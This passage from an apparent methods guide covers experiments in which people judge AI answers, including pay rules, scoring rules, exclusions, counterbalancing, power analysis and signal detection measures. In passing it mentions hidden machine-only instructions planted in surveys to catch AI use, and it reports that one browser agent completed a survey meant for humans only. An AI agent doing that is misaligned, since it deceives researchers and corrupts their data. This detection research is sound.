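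The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answers, even on images where accepting would have been better, and hardly changed accuracy. Some people also gamed the bonuses by choosing to solve the image and then entering the AI's answer. If every such match counts as agreement, the reported rates imply that offering the bonus on every image cut total agreement with the AI by only 7 to 9 points, not 37. Paying judges for each rejection would cause a similar problem.

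*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. About half mention a bonus, and most give no reason for the amounts. Only 12 discuss how pay may have affected the results, and only five discuss how the researchers explained the pay to participants. A judge who misunderstands the pay rule can't respond to it as intended, so Holstein and colleagues tested people on the rule and excluded anyone who failed twice.

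### Proper scoring rules

Some experimenters use a scoring rule to pay judges based partly on their stated confidence. The rule is proper if judges can't expect to earn more by misreporting their confidence.

The rule that Wen and colleagues used for programs isn't proper. Judges got $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for an incorrect verdict at 75%, and $1 for an incorrect verdict at full confidence. If p is the chance that the judge's verdict is right, the expected payments are:

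- **Full confidence:** 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- **75% confidence:** 4p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- **Unsure:** 2

| Chance of being right | Full confidence | 75% confidence | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $9.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming full confidence earns more on average than claiming 75% whenever a judge's chance of being right is above one in six. Judges can always choose the likelier verdict, so their chance of being right is at least 50%, and claiming full confidence always earns the most on average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring rule isn't proper. They wanted to discourage judges from answering "unsure", and they caution against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Judges often chose 75% anyway, so they weren't simply maximizing their pay.

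The pay rule pays the same for accepting and rejecting, but it can still change both acceptance rates because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. Suppose a judge can't tell whether a program is right for 40 of 100 right programs and 40 of 100 wrong ones. If the judge answers "unsure" for all 80, they all count as rejections. If the pay rule leads the judge to guess instead, about 20 of each become acceptances, and both acceptance rates rise by about 20 percentage points.

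A quadratic rule is proper. With r as the stated confidence, it could pay 9 − 8 × (1 − r)² dollars for a correct verdict and 9 − 8 × r² for an incorrect one. The highest and lowest payments are then the same as before:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Incorrect | Pays best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $9.00 | $1.00 | above 87.5% |
| 75% | $8.50 | $4.50 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
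| Unsure | $7.00 | $7.00 | below 62.5% |

This rule rewards honesty but gives judges less reason to work. Checking a program until they are certain raises their expected pay by $2 (from $7 to $9), compared with $4 (from $5 to $9) under the original rule. If the experiment needs only a verdict, the simplest solution is to pay a fixed amount for each correct verdict and ask about confidence without paying for it.

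### What a perfect judge would do

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision bad only if they can say what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. That person would need to know the options, the payoffs, how often each outcome occurs, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome.

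In one example, people decide whether to book a flight. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Declining loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is delayed. Booking has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of delay is below about 36%, so someone who declines a flight with a 40% chance of delay has decided correctly. But if that flight leaves on time, a researcher who scores accuracy will count the decision as a mistake.

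Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published from 2018 to 2021, that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best response, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Of the 39 studies, seven used the same rule to pay participants and to score their answers, and 14 paid a flat amount.

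The criticism is a serious problem for claims that people "over-rely" on AI, but less so for comparisons of formats. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can still show that one display leads to better results than another. Without a stated goal, though, some judges will try to avoid false acceptances and others false rejections, which adds noise. Experimenters can easily tell judges the pay rule and the share of wrong answers, and score verdicts by that pay rule. It is harder to convey how often a given kind of explanation accompanies a wrong answer. Hullman and colleagues suggest showing people a sample of labeled examples first.

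### Feedback after each item

If judges find out after each verdict whether they were right, they also learn how far to trust the AI. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser whose advice was always right in some groups and always wrong in others. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people didn't work out which kind of adviser they had.

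Even with feedback, people learned slowly. In the first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of its students on the fifth question, though they had felt unsure about that question.

Telling judges whether each output was correct mixes the effect of the format with that of the AI's track record, because a run of errors will probably make judges more inclined to reject later outputs. The results then apply to users who quickly find out whether the AI was right, such as programmers who run its code, but not to people who take its legal advice. Unless the intended users will get such feedback, it is better to give it only on practice items.

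### Judges who secretly use AI

A judge who pastes the question into a chatbot is no longer a weak judge. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time with one format and 80% with another. If a fifth of the judges in each group secretly copy answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the scores become 67% and 83%, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16.

Judges who secretly use AI can also create a false difference between formats, because text is easier to paste into a chatbot than a graph. Suppose judges working alone are right 70% of the time with either format, and those who use a chatbot are right 95% of the time. If 30% of the judges who see text use a chatbot, compared with 5% of those who see a graph, the text group will score 77.5% and the graph group about 71%.

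Estimates of how many online participants use AI vary widely. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using it. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on one page. That is a rough upper limit on AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

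Both estimates concern written answers. A judge who only clicks "accept" or "reject" has nothing to paste, so it helps to ask for a written reason or the faulty step as well. The available checks all have weaknesses:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** Suspected use on Prolific fell from 4 of 50 people to none, which could be chance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect written answers online, adds that a warning may give participants the idea.
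- **Asking afterwards whether they used AI.** On Prolific, nobody admitted it, although participants knew that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants then gave worthless answers, and at least 27% still seemed to use AI.
- **Hidden instructions that only a machine would read.** These caught 1.6% of participants in the main study by Rilla and colleagues. Several people who passed this and every other check still submitted identical nonsense.
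- **Excluding fast workers.** Suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though chance could explain the difference.

Suspected AI users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, which 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. Perhaps they had a chatbot write their written answers and clicked the others carelessly. Judges who click carelessly would push both acceptance rates towards 50%.

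Some participants may have an AI agent operate the browser and complete the whole study for them. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three such agents on a survey that asked for human answers only. Gemini's and Claude's agents refused every time, while Perplexity's finished 7 of 30 attempts. Across all versions of the survey, the agents that finished nearly always said they were AI when asked.

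A completed small task no longer proves that a person did the work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. The models got every addition problem right, at a small fraction of what a person would earn. They counted the zeros in a grid correctly only 27% of the time. Newer models usually did better, though, so counting zeros is unlikely to remain a useful test for long.

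The most reliable way to check whether online judges are getting help is to have some judges from the same population work under supervision. If the online judges do much better than the supervised ones on bare answers, they probably are.

### Excluding judges

Exclusion rules are safest when they don't depend on the verdicts being studied. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues dropped 17 of 140 students. Fourteen failed an easy attention check, one looked up answers, and two averaged under five seconds per question in the opening survey. These rules remove careless people whether or not they believed the AI.

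Dropping judges for poor results can create a false difference between formats. Suppose every judge guesses on ten answers shown as text and ten shown as a graph, so the true score is 50% for both. The experimenter then drops everyone who got fewer than five of the graph answers right, assuming they didn't understand the graph. This removes about 38% of the judges. The rest average 60% on the graph, because the unlucky guessers have been removed, and still 50% on the text, so the graph appears to be 10 points better.

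If each judge sees only one format, the same cut-off usually makes a real difference look smaller instead, because it removes more low scorers from the worse format. With true scores of 60% and 50%, dropping every judge who scores below five out of ten raises the averages to 65% and 60%, which halves the difference.

Excluding judges can also inflate the measured effect by changing the population. If a format helps 70% of judges by 20 points and the weakest 30% not at all, the average gain is 14 points. Excluding the weakest judges raises the average to 20 points, but that figure doesn't apply to everyone who will use the format.

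Wen and colleagues removed people after the practice items, so the main results could not influence who was excluded. An experimenter who has to exclude people later should set the exclusion rule before seeing any verdicts, report how many people it removed from each format, and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

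## Assigning answers to judges and choosing the sample size

After recruiting the judges and preparing the answers, the experimenter has to decide which judge sees which answer in which format, and how many verdicts to collect.

### One format per judge or all of them

If each judge sees only one format, one group may happen to be more lenient than the other, and this can look like a format effect. Having every judge see every format avoids this, because a judge's leniency then affects all the formats alike and cancels out. It can also greatly reduce the number of judges needed. For a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is typical in psychology, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) gives a sample size of 99 people in each of two groups, but only 51 people in all if everyone takes part in both conditions. Both figures are for 80% power,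 which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real.

The drawback is carry-over, where the first format changes how people judge the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new judges catch 50% of wrong answers in plain text and 65% in a graph. Working with the graph also teaches them where errors tend to be, so they catch 60% when they move on to plain text. Starting with plain text teaches them nothing that helps with the graph. Half the judges start with each format:

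| | First half of session | Second half of session |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in the graph | 65% | 65% |
| Errors caught in plain text | 50% | 60% |
| Advantage of the graph | 15 points | 5 points |

The average advantage is 10 points, although the graph is 15 points better for someone who has seen neither format. Counterbalancing, where half the judges start with each format, doesn't solve this. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, show that it works only if carry-over is equal in both directions. They suggest comparing the effect in the two halves of the experiment, though in a small sample chance can create or hide a gap. If carry-over looks serious, the experimenter can use only the first half, which is a valid experiment with one format per judge.

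*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided carry-over by having each person judge only one debate or consultancy. This is the safest arrangement, but it requires the most participants. The study needed 507 people to collect 507 decisions.

Judges who see several formats can also guess what the experiment is about and try harder with the format they think should do best. This may matter less than expected. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the measured effects. As a simple precaution, researchers can describe the study broadly as research on how people check AI answers, and ask judges at the end what they thought it was testing.

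Showing every judge all the formats works well when the formats are familiar and judges learn little from them. Giving each judge only one format is better if a format might change how people check answers or how much they trust the AI.

Random assignment has to continue until recruitment ends. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the researchers excluded many more people from some conditions than from others. For example, they excluded 38 who saw only the AI's label and 9 who saw its most interactive display. After assigning 400 people at random, they placed the remaining 151 in the conditions that had too few. Late recruits may differ from early ones, so this can create a difference between conditions that is unrelated to the format. It would have been safer to keep assigning people at random, with a higher chance of placing them in those conditions,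 and to account for the changed odds in the analysis.

### Rotating the questions

A judge who sees the same question twice may remember the first verdict. But if each format has its own questions, the format with the easier ones will look better. A rotation solves both problems. The experimenter splits 60 questions into three sets and the judges into three groups:

| | Questions 1–20 | Questions 21–40 | Questions 41–60 |
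|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Bare answer | Reasoning steps | Graph |
| Group 2 | Reasoning steps | Graph | Bare answer |
| Group 3 | Graph | Bare answer | Reasoning steps |

Every question appears in every format, and no judge sees a question twice. Each set should contain the same share of wrong answers. If the experimenter has both a right and a wrong answer to every question, six groups of judges instead of three let each question appear with each answer in every format.

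### Randomizing the order

The columns of that table are sets of questions, not stages of the session. If all judges saw plain text first and the graph second, practice could make the graph look better, or tiredness could make it look worse. Either effect could have distorted the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, in which judges saw outputs from the training rounds in order.

In another example, from *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), people judged four health claims with an AI's help and then four without it. Accuracy was 88.6% with help and 69.2% without it in one group, and 92.1% and 64.3% in another. Shuffling the claims didn't separate the effect of the AI's help from the effect of order, because the help always came first. Tiredness over eight claims probably doesn't explain a gap of 19 to 28 points, but the true benefit of the AI could be several points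 larger or smaller.

The simplest solution is to shuffle questions and formats together for each judge. If constant switching would confuse judges, the experimenter can group the questions into one block per format and vary the order of the blocks. Three formats have six possible orders, and *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) used all six for its three interfaces. Four formats have 24 possible orders, but four of them (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB) are enough to put each format in each position once and directly after every other format once. This is a Williams design, which *When Should Users Check?* (2025) used to order the tasks in a study of people checking AI agents.

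The order of right and wrong answers may matter too. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 359 people checked whether an AI had placed a box around a face in blurred images. The AI improved from 40% to 80% correct for one group and declined from 80% to 40% for another. Both groups corrected the boxes equally well. The order made a small difference only on hard images with a wrong box, where people who had seen most of the errors early kept slightly less of the AI's placement. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw correct outputs first relied on the AI too much. Shuffling the answers takes almost no effort, so it is sensible to do it anyway.

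### Repeated judgments by the same person

Two verdicts by the same judge provide less information than verdicts by two different judges, because a lenient judge tends to be lenient both times. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per judge, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge. The 75 judges in Kirchner and colleagues' main study made 15,983 judgments, or about 213 each. If ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 212 × 0.02, or about 5.2, and the roughly 16,000 judgments carry as much information as about 3,000 independent ones.

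If judges accept half of the wrong answers on average, even a correlation (ρ) of 0.02 means that most judges' individual acceptance rates lie between about 36% and 64%. If ρ were 0.10, the 16,000 judgments would give only as much information as about 720 independent ones.

More judgments from the same people soon stop helping. With ρ at 0.02, judgments from 75 judges can never be worth more than 3,750 independent judgments (75 ÷ 0.02). If 750 judges gave 21 judgments each, the total would be almost the same, but it would be worth about 11,000 independent judgments. *How Many Participants?* found the same pattern in reaction-time experiments, where spreading a fixed number of trials over more people usually gave more power. The number of judges is limited in practice because each new one needs instructions and practice.

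This calculation applies to a single format's error rate and to comparisons between groups that each see one format. Kirchner and colleagues showed every judge solutions from every version of the model, so each judge's general leniency largely cancels out of their comparisons. They therefore lost much less information than the design effect suggests, unless the judges differed greatly in which version they found easier to check.

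### Repeated judgments of the same question

Verdicts on the same question are also related, because some errors fool nearly everyone. A mixed model accounts for judges and questions together. For wrong answers shown in two formats, it is:

log-odds of acceptance = a + (b + sᵢ + tⱼ) × format + uᵢ + vⱼ

The format is 0 or 1, and b is its average effect. For judge i, uᵢ is general leniency and sᵢ is how far the format's effect on that judge differs from the average. For question j, vⱼ is how convincing the wrong answer is and tⱼ is how far the format's effect on that question differs from the average. The model treats these four terms as random effects, meaning draws from a wider population of judges and questions whose spread it estimates. In the lme4 package for the statistics program R, the model is:

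`glmer(accept ~ format + (format | judge) + (format | question), family = binomial)`

If each judge sees only one format, the judge term becomes `(1 | judge)`, because you can't estimate how the format's effect varies between judges.

Pesenti and colleagues included uᵢ and vⱼ but not sᵢ or tⱼ. Omitting those terms is common, but it can make p-values too small if a format helps with some questions and not with others.

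Including questions as random effects lets the researcher generalize to questions that weren't in the experiment. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the questions used needn't be a random sample, as long as the researcher could have chosen others.

More judges can't make up for too few questions. Suppose a format lowers false acceptance by 10 points on average, but the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten questions, the average effect has a standard error of 20 ÷ √10, or 6.3 points, even with unlimited judges. The experiment would detect the effect only about 30% of the time. With 40 questions, it would detect the effect about 87% of the time.

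The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* shows how much a result can depend on a few questions. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw a language model's explanations and 27.5% when they saw only its predictions. Each figure comes from 20 people and the same four wrong answers. If one explanation had led everyone to correct its error and the other three had made no difference, the gap would still have been 18 points. The result is decent evidence about those four explanations but weak evidence about LSAT explanations in general.

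### How many wrong answers to show

Suppose the false acceptance rate is 50% with one format, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 40% with the other. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments of wrong answers per format is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)²

The last two products in the middle bracket add up to 0.4 × 0.6, so the bracket is each rate multiplied by one minus itself, 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. The result is about 385, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a safe target. Other differences need very different numbers:

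| False acceptance falls | Wrong answers judged, per format |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 45% | about 1,570 |
| From 50% to 40% | about 390 |
| From 50% to 30% | about 90 |
| From 20% to 10% | about 200 |

Only judgments of wrong answers count towards these numbers, because the false acceptance rate is calculated from them alone. Getting 390 such judgments takes 780 judgments per format if half the answers are wrong, and 7,800 if 5% are wrong. Palod and colleagues had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers per format.

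The 390 judgments also have to be independent. If each judge sees one format and 20 wrong answers, a ρ of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.38. For each format, the experimenter then needs about 540 judgments of wrong answers, or 27 judges. Variation between questions raises the required number of judgments further.

For more complicated designs, researchers simulate the experiment many times and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed model to a pilot with 57 people, simulated samples of up to 500, and chose 300. A pilot can help estimate how much judges and questions vary, but it is too small to estimate the format effect reliably. Trattner recommends planning for the smallest effect that would matter.

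### Fixing the plan in advance

An experimenter who compares four formats with an answer-only baseline on false acceptance, true acceptance and time has 12 tests to choose from. If no format has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the experimenter files a dated plan that names the main comparison, the main outcome, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the statistical model. The plan should also name a simpler model to use if a mixed model fails to fit.

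One main outcome is best, such as the difference in false acceptance between two named formats. Judges can lower false acceptance just by rejecting more answers, so the plan should also state how large a fall in true acceptance is tolerable. If several comparisons matter equally, the Holm correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 12, the next below 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on until one misses its threshold. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this correction.

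### Testing for the absence of an effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that two formats are equally easy to check. To show that they are, the experimenter decides beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, for example 5 points either way. The formats count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within those bounds.

Suppose judges accept 50% of wrong answers with one format and 48% with the other, with 390 independent judgments of wrong answers per format. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the result doesn't establish that the formats are equivalent within 5 points either. If the true acceptance rates were equal, the experimenter would need about 1,700 judgments of wrong answers per format for an 80% chance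 of establishing that equivalence.

The study that Trattner describes ended with this kind of uncertainty. Its 474 participants completed a practice session with or without an AI, then judged new claims without AI about a week later. In the group that had practiced with the AI, people who had seen the evidence first did slightly worse than those who had seen the AI's answer first (p = 0.052). The test for equivalence within 5 points was also inconclusive, so the study didn't establish a difference or rule out one large enough to matter.

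## Scoring false acceptance and false rejection

In the invented example near the start, judges were 70% accurate with both formats. They accepted 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones with format A, but 65% and 25% with format B. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, can show whether B makes errors easier to see or just makes people less willing to accept answers.

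### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression on a scale from "clearly wrong" to "clearly right". Right answers look better on average, but some look odd and some wrong answers look convincing. The impressions therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The judge sets a threshold on the scale and accepts every answer above it.

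Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero the curves coincide and the judge can't tell right from wrong. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means a leaning to accept, and a positive c a leaning to reject. Both follow from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

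c = −½ × [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In spreadsheets, the function is called NORM.S.INV.

For format A, d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64. For format B, d′ is 1.06 and c is 0.14. The formats differ mainly in the criterion, c. With only 20 right and 20 wrong answers per format, chance could easily explain the 0.22 gap in d′.

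A change in c can mean that judges moved their threshold or that both curves moved, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) point out in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. For example, a persuasive format might make every answer look better while judges keep the same threshold. The error rates would be the same as if judges had lowered their threshold, but telling judges to be stricter would address only a lowered threshold.

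Papers also differ in what they count as the signal. Chen and colleagues count the error as the signal, so in their paper a negative c means a bias toward rejecting.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

The z function has no finite value at 0% or 100%. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers before calculating each rate. A judge who accepts all four right answers and none of four wrong ones then has acceptance rates of 90% (4.5 ÷ 5) and 10% (0.5 ÷ 5), which give a d′ of 2.56. A judge who performs perfectly on 20 right and 20 wrong answers gets 3.96. Comparing individual judges' scores is therefore misleading if they saw different numbers of answers.

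When the rate of false acceptance or false rejection is close to 0 or 1, a few verdicts can change d′ a lot. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, five language models judged 19 wrong recommendations three times each, giving 285 verdicts per condition. Catching all 285 errors instead of 281 adds almost 0.8 to d′. The models caught nearly every error in every condition, so the small differences in d′ between conditions mean little.

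Pooling all judges' verdicts avoids most of the 0% and 100% rates that occur with individual judges, but it hides differences in their thresholds. Suppose two judges both have a d′ of 1.5, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of +1. Together they accept 68% of correct outputs and 32% of incorrect ones, which gives a pooled d′ of only 0.94.

A better method is to estimate d′ and c in a mixed model like the one in the previous section, with z in place of log-odds:

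z(chance of acceptance) = −c + d′ × right

The variable "right" is ½ for right answers and −½ for wrong ones. Adding terms for the format lets both quantities differ between formats. Random effects for judges and questions account for repeated judgments.

### Curves from confidence ratings

An accept-or-reject verdict shows what happens at one threshold. If judges also rate their confidence, the experimenter can see what would happen at several. These ratings are invented, with 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

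| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers rated this high or higher | Wrong answers rated this high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely right | 40 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| Probably right | 30 | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| Probably wrong | 20 | 30 | 90% | 65% |
| Surely wrong | 10 | 35 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give the acceptance rates if judges accepted everything with at least that rating. Plotting the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives:

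AUC = ½ × sum of (true acceptance rate at this point + at the previous point) × (rise in false acceptance rate)

For the table, this is 0.02 + 0.1375 + 0.24 + 0.3325 = 0.73. Straight lines slightly underestimate the area under a smooth curve.

Multiplying z(AUC) by the square root of 2 converts the AUC to the d′ scale, which gives 0.87 here. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this conversion for language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It also tests whether signal detection theory fits these judges by changing the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts. If it does, both changes should affect only the criterion.

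Judges get a higher AUC when their confidence is well placed. That is useful if an organization will send doubtful answers to a second reviewer, but less relevant if it will act on a plain yes or no.

### When the curves have different widths

The formula for d′ assumes that checkers' impressions of right answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. This may well be false for AI answers, because wrong ones can range from absurd to almost perfect.

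Suppose impressions of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and impressions of right answers average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who accepts everything above 0 accepts 93% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1.5. If the judge raises the threshold to 1.5, the rates fall to 50% and 16%, and d′ falls to 1.0. The judge's sensitivity appears to drop by a third, although only the threshold has changed.

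Comparing d′ between formats is therefore least reliable when their criteria differ greatly. The experimenter can't check the assumption of equal widths from accept-or-reject verdicts alone. With confidence ratings, the experimenter can plot z(true acceptance rate) against z(false acceptance rate) for each cut-off. If the widths are equal, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope is clearly different from 1, the AUC is the safer measure.

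### What other scores leave out

These three judges all have a d′ of 1 and differ only in their criterion. Half of the answers are wrong:

| | Trusting (c = −1) | Neutral (c = 0) | Suspicious (c = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 93% | 69% | 31% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Precision | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

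The neutral judge scores highest on accuracy, the suspicious judge on precision and the trusting judge on F1. A format that only shifts judges' criterion for accepting an answer can therefore raise any of these scores without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, making trusting judges neutral raises accuracy by 7 points.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so it equals one minus what Palod and colleagues call "false trust". It doesn't measure how many right answers the judge rejected. A judge who accepts only one answer out of 100 has perfect precision if that answer is right.

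F scores combine precision with recall, which here is the true acceptance rate:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally (β = 1), while F0.5 gives precision more weight (β = 0.5). Neither gives direct credit for rejecting wrong answers. If half of the answers are wrong, a judge who accepts every answer without reading it gets an F1 of 0.67.

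Like accuracy, precision and F scores change with the prevalence of wrong answers. The balanced verifiability score of Zhu and colleagues gives right and wrong answers equal weight, but it can still change if checkers shift their criterion for accepting an answer.

"Overreliance" sometimes just means the false acceptance rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a narrower definition, in which the person first answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. Either way, a judge who rejects everything has no overreliance at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore reports two measures together:

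- **Relative self-reliance:** how often people keep a right first answer when the AI's advice is wrong.
- **Relative AI reliance:** how often people with a wrong first answer switch to the AI's right one.

This pair of measures separates the two kinds of mistake, but only when the person initially disagrees with the AI. It also requires an initial answer from the person, which most accept-or-reject experiments don't collect. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that these measures are commonly used, as are over-reliance and under-reliance, but that there is little agreement on which to choose.

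### Five formats rescored

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how much the choice of score can matter. Four of each person's eight problems, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, were the same for everyone, and the experimenters drew the other four at random. Palod and colleagues report neither d′ nor c, so the last two columns are a new calculation from their acceptance rates:

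| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

The full reasoning trace does as well on d′ as the arguments for and against, though Palod and colleagues say only the arguments improve discrimination. People shown the trace are also more inclined to accept, which explains why their false acceptance rate is no lower than the baseline's.

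The sample is too small to show whether d′ differs between the two formats. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, before allowing for repeated judgments by the same people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.5 in favor of the two-sided arguments to 0.5 in favor of the trace. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 would require judgments of about 580 right and 580 wrong answers per format, and this study had about 100 of each. Chance could also explain the difference in criterion (p = 0.13).

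Neither format clearly beats the bare answer. d′ is about 0.4 higher with each, with p-values of 0.11 for the trace and 0.14 for the two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues report that the two-sided arguments significantly improved accuracy over the bare answer (p = 0.032), using a mixed model that accounts for people and questions. But their simple 95% interval for that gain runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes zero. The mixed model's interval is about as narrow as 350 independent verdicts per format would give, but the two-sided arguments and the bare answer had only 192 each. Accounting for repeated judgments would normally widen the interval, so the p-value of 0.032 is probably too small.

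The same model found almost identical accuracy for the trace and the two-sided arguments (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93).

Palod and colleagues also rank the formats by F scores. The trace has the highest F1, at 0.658, but accepting everything unread would score 0.67. They report the highest F0.5 for the two-sided arguments, at 0.606, against 0.589 for the trace. But the precision and recall they report for the trace, 57.9% and 76.0%, give an F0.5 of 0.608, which puts the trace slightly ahead on this score too.

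According to the paper's introduction, two-sided arguments help most when people aren't confident that they could solve the problem. This holds for people who thought they might solve it with more time, but not for those who said they couldn't solve it, whose accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with the two-sided arguments. These subgroups are even smaller, so they are too small to answer the question either.

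The experimenters asked people to rate their confidence in each verdict on a seven-point scale. Combining those ratings with the verdicts would give an ROC curve for each format and make it possible to check whether d′ is a fair summary.

### Advice that moves the criterion

Two papers from 2026 apply signal detection theory to people who receive AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. These rates imply that people could barely tell good advice from bad (d′ of about 0.43) and leaned strongly towards rejecting advice (c of about 0.63).

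That leaning lowered accuracy, because the AI was usually right when it and the person disagreed. Out of every 100 cases, they disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up with the right answer in about 17.5 of the 34 cases. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have been right in about 21. A neutral criterion is best only when the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

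Four of the datasets also included conditions in which the AI explained its advice. Across 16 such conditions, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in sensitivity or criterion. Explanations may help in some cases, but these results give little reason to expect them to improve discrimination by default.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some people worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Recommendations lowered the criterion for saying that the theme was present by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them, but had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the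 criterion compared with working alone.

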